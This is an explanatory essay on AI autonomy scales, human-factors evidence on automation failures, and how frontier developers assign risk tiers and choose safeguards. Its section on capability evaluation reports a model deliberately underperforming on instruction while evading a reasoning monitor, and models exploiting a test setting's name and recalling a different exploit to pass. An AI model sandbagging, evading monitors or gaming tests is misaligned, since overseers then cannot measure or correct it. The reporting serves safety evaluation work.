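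Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, apply the same distinction to robots. Their employer, Wybe Labs, wrote two of the three schemes they recommend, and nobody has yet peer-reviewed the proposal. Under the proposal, permission would cover one robot doing one type of task at one site, so evidence from a care home would not justify the same autonomy in a private house. To qualify for a moderate level of autonomy in an institution, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours). Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these figures empirically.

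### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues estimate an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that connects the language model to its tools and users. This is cheaper than running the agent to test it, and avoids the risk that it will do damage during the test. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents.

They grade five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact: what actions it can take, and how much of its surroundings it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how freely agents within the system interact, when they consult a person, and how well people can see what the agents are doing. Many of the grades come from settings in the code. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent always asks for human input, never asks, or asks only about when to stop. Another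 determines whether it runs in a container that shields the host computer.

Three researchers graded ten applications. Eight got the highest grade for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got it for human involvement because they included agents that never consult the user. Cihon and colleagues measured the researchers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The overall value was 0.64, which they call substantial.

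Agreement was 0.67 for how agents interact, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.47 for visibility and only 0.30 for actions. The low figure for actions is a concern because an agent's actions bear most directly on the harm it can do. The figure may be partly an artefact, since chance agreement is high when most applications get the same grade. But Cihon and colleagues also found that agreement was low partly because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's standard settings do not reveal.

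Their results also show why five grades are hard to combine into one level. AutoTx never consults its user, while GPT-Academic always does. But GPT-Academic gets the highest grade for actions, surroundings and interaction between agents, and AutoTx gets the middle grade for all three. Which one is more autonomous depends on whether human involvement counts for more than potential impact.

Code inspection also cannot show how an agent behaves in an unfamiliar situation or whether its user pays attention. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on what kinds of action require approval, but their three grades do not record this.

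### The lumberjack effect

All these scales describe how much a person is supposed to do. Human-factors researchers have studied whether the person can do it, mainly through what they call the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the name comes from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but performance should suffer more when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing.

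Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counts as a higher degree. The researchers ranked the degrees and the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. This method suits an ordinal scale because it does not depend on the distance between levels.

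As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but performance got worse when people had to take over from failed automation (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness and operators' reported workload also declined (−0.29 across 11 experiments and −0.24 across 12, respectively), though both results were of borderline statistical significance. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

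These averages show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. The researchers counted statistically insignificant differences as ties and ignored the size of the others. A tau of −0.34 could therefore reflect small or large losses.

The trade-off appeared strongest when automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. If so, designers should worry much more about this boundary than about most other steps on the scale. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

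### Tests with professional operators

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex work such as flying an airliner or running a reactor. In the four experiments with other participants, more automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three measured situation awareness and found no effect. Only one measured performance after a failure, and it also found no effect. This is too little evidence to show that the lumberjack effect disappears among professionals, but it gives designers little reason to count on the effect.

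In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies from nuclear power simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of events, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study did not compare levels of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

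Levels of automation can also be hard to assign. For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long automatic devices were active and how much operators did by hand. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgement, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. If specialists cannot agree on a level even with detailed records of one plant, they can hardly use it to predict performance there.

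The other two studies, both from 2002, varied the automation of operators' procedures. At the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. If each participant worked at all three levels of automation, the statistics they report imply that there were only six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

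Jamieson and Skraaning published the remaining study as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). Workload and performance during failures did not change as the theory predicts.

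Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The experimenters varied how automated the computerised procedures were, but those procedures kept working throughout. The failure was in the plant's pressure relief system, where a valve did not close. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, and a more capable assistant that keeps working might well help operators deal with a broken valve. This is their strongest objection, because no new analysis of the same data could answer it.

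They also questioned measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated this complaint and pointed out that the measure had worked well in another experiment in the same laboratory. That shows that it measures something, which may not be awareness of the plant's current state.

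According to Wickens and colleagues, the experiment may also have had too few crews to detect a real difference, with eight in each condition. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not have revealed a trade-off between routine work and failures. The operators' ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since they reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect.

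The experiment therefore gives little reason to abandon the lumberjack effect, but Wickens and colleagues call its application to complex workplaces an open question. Some evidence from similar settings supports them. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that higher automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but also lowered situation awareness.

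Research on driving suggests that human performance depends heavily on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that situation awareness deteriorates when drivers turn to other tasks, as a highly automated car allows them to. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving. The SAE level is the same whether or not the driver looks at the road, so it cannot account for this difference.

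Design may matter too. NASA training material says that making automation's workings visible can reduce the problems that follow a failure. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

The experiments justify caution about relying on a human to approve an AI agent's actions, especially when the agent chooses those actions. They do not show how often an approver will miss an error at level 3 or level 4. A developer who needs that rate would have to measure it with the actual agent, its users and realistic failures.

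### Whether to keep using levels

David Kaber, a human-factors researcher at North Carolina State University, accepts that experiments on levels of automation have produced inconsistent results, but he wants to refine the levels rather than drop them because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts poorly, and they suspect that finer levels would not predict any better.

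They also cite people who tried to use levels in practice. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun with a simple hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system in many ways, and they changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is harder to dismiss because they had used the levels.

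The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focus designers on the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operators work together. A single level also hides the fact that a system performs many functions at once. A drone's crew might leave navigation entirely to the computer but decide for themselves whether to fire, and might divide the work differently during take-off.

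The board proposed replacing levels with a framework for design decisions. Designers would specify which decisions and responsibilities belong to the computer and which to people. They would also specify how that division changes during a mission and between the vehicle's operator and more senior commanders, and what trade-offs it involves. This takes more work than assigning a level and does not produce a simple threshold that a regulator could enforce. But it identifies who must be able to intervene and when, which a safeguard based on human control needs to specify.

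## How a system is assigned to a tier when the evidence is uncertain

A level is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a system has reached it, and they cannot observe that directly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, compares the task to measurement in the social sciences. Evaluators observe test scores, the results of attempts to make the system misbehave, and the conditions in which people will use it. From these they infer the risk of catastrophe and report it as a tier. The tier is valid if it reflects the real risk and reliable if different evaluators would choose the same one. Kasirzadeh analysed the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, but developers still have to make this kind of inference.

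To assign a system to a tier, evaluators choose a threat model, find tests that stand in for the threat, elicit the system's best performance, allow a margin for error, ask experts what the results mean and decide what to do. A mistake at any step can put the system in too low a tier, which leaves people exposed to harm, or too high a tier, which burdens a harmless product with unnecessary safety measures.

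### From the threat model to a test score

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known biological threat. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI bases its tests on the hypothesis that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists acquire through practice. If the real obstacle is getting materials, a model that teaches laboratory skills well will look more dangerous than it is.

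A threat model that omits a route to harm has the opposite effect. Kasirzadeh points out that evaluators who test each model alone will miss attackers who combine several models, none of which is dangerous by itself. Developers may also worry about an ability before they know where to set a threshold for it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provided for a list of such abilities, which Anthropic promised to keep assessing. A model could acquire one of these abilities without automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

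Evaluators can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tests. A proxy overstates capability if the model has already seen the answers or finds a shortcut. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra failed to exploit it, but recalled another published flaw and used that. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of a model worked out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true", that only one of five candidates was genuine.

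Refusals can make a proxy understate capability. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI takes as the expert baseline. OpenAI also counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raises the score to 90%. These figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. Leaving out the refused questions, as the nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore exceeds the baseline if refusals are counted as successes or left out, but not if they are counted as failures.

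The score also depends on elicitation, because weak prompting makes a model look less capable. Even experienced testers make this mistake. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities as a result (Anthropic, 2026).

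A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

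Strong elicitation can overstate what most attackers would achieve. In its hardest cyber tests, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the task. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but few criminals may be able to afford it.

### Margins and expert judgement

Because tests can miss abilities and models improve between tests, developers may treat a system as having crossed a threshold when it is only close. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that no current technique could predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Kasirzadeh wants larger margins at the higher levels. A larger margin places more borderline systems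 in a higher tier, which reduces the risk of rating a system too low but increases the risk of rating it too high.

The threshold for a test score is an estimate. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI uses 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with PhDs. Astra scored 48%. With so few scientists, the threshold depends on one or two scores. For three new tests related to the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it says was difficult to do. If a threshold is too high, a dangerous model could score below it.

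Experts must then combine conflicting results. Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High capability in biology, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The assigned tier also depends on how many tests a model must pass. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of passing each of four independent tests by mistake, it would have a 34% chance of passing at least one. Requiring a model to pass all four would almost eliminate that error, but a dangerous model that failed just one would be placed in too low a tier.

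Employees may also prefer a reading of the evidence that lets their company release its product. Kasirzadeh suggests making developers financially responsible for misclassifications and having outside panels refine the criteria. Both would give someone a reason to look for systems placed in too low a tier, though a developer facing penalties might also classify everything too high.

### Deciding before the answer is known

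Suppose a developer has to assign a tier to a system that succeeds on 45% of a set of test tasks, and the threshold is 50%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar tasks, is 5 percentage points, about what 100 independent tasks would give. The threshold is therefore one standard error above the score.

Suppose also that the evaluators start with a flat prior, which means that before the test they consider every true success rate equally likely. After the test, their estimate of the true rate follows a normal distribution centred on 0.45, and the probability that the system has passed the threshold is

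P(true rate > 0.50) = 1 − Φ((0.50 − 0.45) / 0.05) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the mean.

Whether 16% is enough to justify a safeguard depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of the safeguard, L the expected loss if the system has crossed the threshold without protection, and e the fraction of that loss the safeguard prevents. If p is the probability of a crossing, the safeguard is worth having when

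p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L)

If the loss L is 20 times the safeguard's cost C, and the safeguard would prevent the whole loss, the developer should act whenever p, the probability that the system has reached the threshold, exceeds 5%. At 16%, the expected loss from doing nothing is about 3.2 times the cost of the safeguard, so the safeguard is justified even though the system is probably still below the threshold.

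Under the same assumptions, the developer should act once the measured score reaches about 0.42, which leaves a margin for error of 8 points below the threshold. If the standard error were 10 points instead of 5, the developer would have to act at about 0.34. More precise tests therefore let a developer wait longer without accepting more risk.

Whether the developer should act depends on the assumptions. If the safeguard prevents only half the loss, the required probability rises to 10%, which is still below the estimated 16%. If the loss is only four times the cost of a fully effective safeguard, the required probability is 25% and the developer should not act. The prior matters even more. If earlier systems had led the evaluators to expect a true rate of about 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.05, combining that expectation with the test result would give an estimate of 0.40 and lower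 the probability from 16% to 0.2%. If instead poor elicitation had lowered the score by 5 points, the probability would be 50%, and the standard error would not reflect this error.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it includes the chance that somebody will misuse the system. The calculation also treats harm as beginning exactly at the threshold, although a system just below it may be almost as dangerous. The calculation is still useful because it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about how to act on it.

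### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained why it was rewriting its policy that February. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high.

A model that fails a test of routine virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through virology, so a failure is reassuring. Passing shows only that a lack of knowledge would not stop the model from doing so. In a post for the research organisation METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance recalls that this reassurance began to disappear in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

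*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

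The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would be without AI.

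So few people succeeded that the trial could not give a more precise result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few participants finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

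If a company had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success on a typical task, these figures would imply roughly a 13% chance that the models had crossed it, assuming uncertainty about the logarithm of the effect is normally distributed. With the costs in the invented example, that chance would justify a safeguard. The trial gives a lower estimate of the risk than the benchmarks do, but doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary.

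The trial could also understate what AI makes possible. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and newer specialised systems make fewer such mistakes. In other ways, the trial was easier than reality. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they completed the steps separately instead of as one project, and the DNA assembly was simplified.

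The forecasts for the trial show that expert judgement is not a dependable substitute for missing data. Specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the trial did not find the large benefit they predicted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. This agreement makes their judgement more reliable in Kasirzadeh's sense, but may not make it more valid. The forecasters also thought that a future trial showing a fivefold benefit would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even with a clear laboratory result, experts would therefore still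 have to judge much of the link between capability and harm.

Trials like this are also slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. Anthropic, which had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, complained that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

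### AI research and a threshold that is hard to rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

A whole job is harder to test than a set of tasks. A junior researcher has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong and decide what to try next, and a test with a clearly defined problem leaves out part of that work. OpenAI uses more numerical tests for its own self-improvement threshold, but these have the same limitation. One test contains 41 real bugs that took OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. With only 41 bugs, the standard error is about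 6 points, and people still have to judge how well debugging represents research as a whole.

The wording of a threshold can add to the uncertainty. When Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, it described a new threshold for AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI doubled the pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. The two can differ considerably, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Until then, better tests could not have settled whether a model had crossed the threshold.

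Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it maintained that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published the sabotage report because, when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every future model that was clearly more capable. Writing a report that turns out to be unnecessary does little harm compared with releasing a model that might sabotage its developers' work, so the decision made sense even if Anthropic considered a crossing unlikely.

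### Cybersecurity and the move to Critical

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how a precautionary classification can become firm with more evidence. The company based its "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August 2026 on a few days of preliminary tests and consultation with experts. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met it.

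OpenAI attributes the change to additional evidence and evaluations but doesn't say which mattered most. Neither ExploitBench nor OpenAI's newer version of it could have settled whether Astra met the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws, because both mainly tested whether Astra could exploit known ones.

The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating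 system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular was less conclusive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which does not confirm OpenAI's rating.

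These findings are compatible, because one successful attack shows that an ability exists, while a failure shows only that the model did not succeed against that target with the time and help it had. But OpenAI's criteria for Critical refer to "many" hardened systems or to "hardened targets" in the plural, and OpenAI describes successes against only one browser and one operating system. The published results make a Critical rating reasonable but not required, and a stricter reader of the criteria could have waited for more evidence.

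OpenAI reached its conclusion about cybersecurity 25 days after its first warning, while the question in biology was still open more than a year after Hong and colleagues began their trial. Evaluators can test for cybersecurity risks by having the model carry out the dangerous act on real software in an isolated laboratory. The biological threat that concerns them depends on what people do with the model's advice over weeks or months, and nobody can safely carry out the full attack as a test.

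### The price of acting early

Taking precautions gave OpenAI time to protect Astra before it knew which tier Astra belonged in, but this was expensive and slowed research. On 7 August the company began using software to monitor all use of Astra, which it had previously required only in some training and testing. By 18 August a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", though the Hugging Face breach caused some of this. The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

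The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good filters take months to develop. Using the filters early also lets developers learn which harmless scientific questions they block. The post proposes testing AI assistance in laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule works best when a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has more reason to act on weak evidence before release.

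The appropriate amount of precaution also depends on the level. Anthropic says it was able to put its stricter biological safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. A higher C in the calculation raises the probability needed to justify acting. A company that adopts an inexpensive filter at a probability of 16% could reasonably want stronger evidence before it stops developing a model altogether.

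Precaution can also make it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act too. Instead, it found that its own uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The invented example suggests one reason, since the test result that gives a 16% chance with a flat prior gives only 0.2% to someone who expected the system to be much weaker. A company can act on its own prior, but it needs stronger evidence to convince a sceptical legislator or competitor.

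Precautionary labels are also hard to remove. If models already pass every quick capability test, another pass gives no reason to lower the tier, and a laboratory trial may not finish until after the company has replaced the model. The company could then keep its safeguards indefinitely without showing that the original danger was real. That may be acceptable for inexpensive filters, but a precautionary label gives outsiders little help in deciding whether everyone should have to adopt them.

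Developers can reduce this problem by reporting what they know separately from what they have decided to do. OpenAI did this with Astra, calling its High rating in biology precautionary but saying it believes Astra "meets" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Both ratings trigger safeguards, but OpenAI claims to have demonstrated the danger only in cybersecurity.

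## How companies derive safeguards from tiers

A company that decides a model has crossed a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, still has to choose the safeguards. The third line of the argument for tiers requires a safeguard that lowers the risk far enough at an acceptable cost. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, during which it stopped prescribing controls for each future level and began asking for an argument that the risk is low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also come to rely on such arguments.

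### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified controls for each level. The levels described both models and safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" was one that needed ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

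Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt without human help. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for those safeguards. Version 2.0, of October 2024, turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, according to the change log in version 3.0 (2026). Under the old rule, Anthropic could have classified every model correctly and still applied safeguards without good reason, because the link between the tier and the risk was a guess.

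Version 2.0 also restricted the term ASL to safeguards. A capability threshold now determined when Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards, and a separate entry determined which standard they had to meet. The company wanted to fit safeguards to particular abilities instead of broad classes of model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs thresholds with standards as follows (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

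| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | ASL-3 for deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them | Probably ASL-4 for both, to be defined later |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, plus an argument that the risks from a model with goals of its own are acceptable |
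| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 for security, probably with a similar argument |

The separation let Anthropic require strong security for a model without also requiring strong filters on customers' questions. But the third row doesn't fit the company's account of the danger very well. ASL-3 security is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights, while Anthropic says in the change log that the threats at AI R&D-4 generally come from a model sabotaging work inside the company and don't depend on theft. The argument required in that row addresses this threat much more directly than the security standard does.

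In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might cross the next biology threshold years before the next AI research threshold, so there may be no single point at which it reaches ASL-4. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

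Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having defined the ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next threshold. Anthropic's point about discrete levels is a good reason not to define one package of safeguards for every ability, but it doesn't justify reaching one biology threshold without having specified tests and safeguards for the next.

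### What ASL-3 requires

The ASL-3 deployment standard sets a required result and lets Anthropic choose how to achieve it. Red-teamers, who test the system by acting as attackers, must show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Help counts as dangerous only if it makes those people much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would. Anthropic must also find and fix successful attacks quickly, monitor whether the protections keep working, and set rules for trusted users who get a less restricted model.

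When it introduced this standard in October 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection. Access controls would match the safeguards to the user. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each request and score the answer as the main model wrote it. In a slower review, a weaker model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff would look for jailbreaks that got through and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

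The policy gives no pass mark for red-teaming. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the right mark depends on how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond. This makes sense, since a weak filter may be tolerable if the company closes an attacker's account within minutes. But without a stated mark, an outsider who knows the red-teaming result cannot tell from the policy whether the model should have passed.

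The security standard is more specific about which attackers it should stop. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular and roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Its planned controls included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and planting fake weights as traps for intruders.

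In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed this standard in the same month it first applied it, by excluding sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's stated reason was that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to lead to this than theft is. This is reasonable if the insider keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but less convincing if the insider publishes them, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy.

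If Anthropic could not meet the standard in time, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject. Failing that, it would have to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also have to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest measures only rarely.

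### Arguments instead of lists

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, keeps capability thresholds but changes what developers should do when a model crosses them. Anthropic had found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future levels, and now uses ASL only for the safeguards on existing models. For each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that certain people, or the model itself, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

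The argument has to cover different people at each threshold. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it has to cover individuals and fairly small teams. For weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it has to cover well-funded groups with expert staff. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, the argument must also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive.

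The document still lists the likely controls, but as ways of making the argument. A developer could use a better control without breaking the rule, but would not comply just by installing every control on the list if attackers could still get through. Anthropic acknowledges the main drawback, that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

The same version also changed a separate commitment, Anthropic's earlier promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now distinguishes between the safeguards it plans to achieve regardless of its rivals and those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to adopt alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It admitted that this situation had not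 yet arisen.

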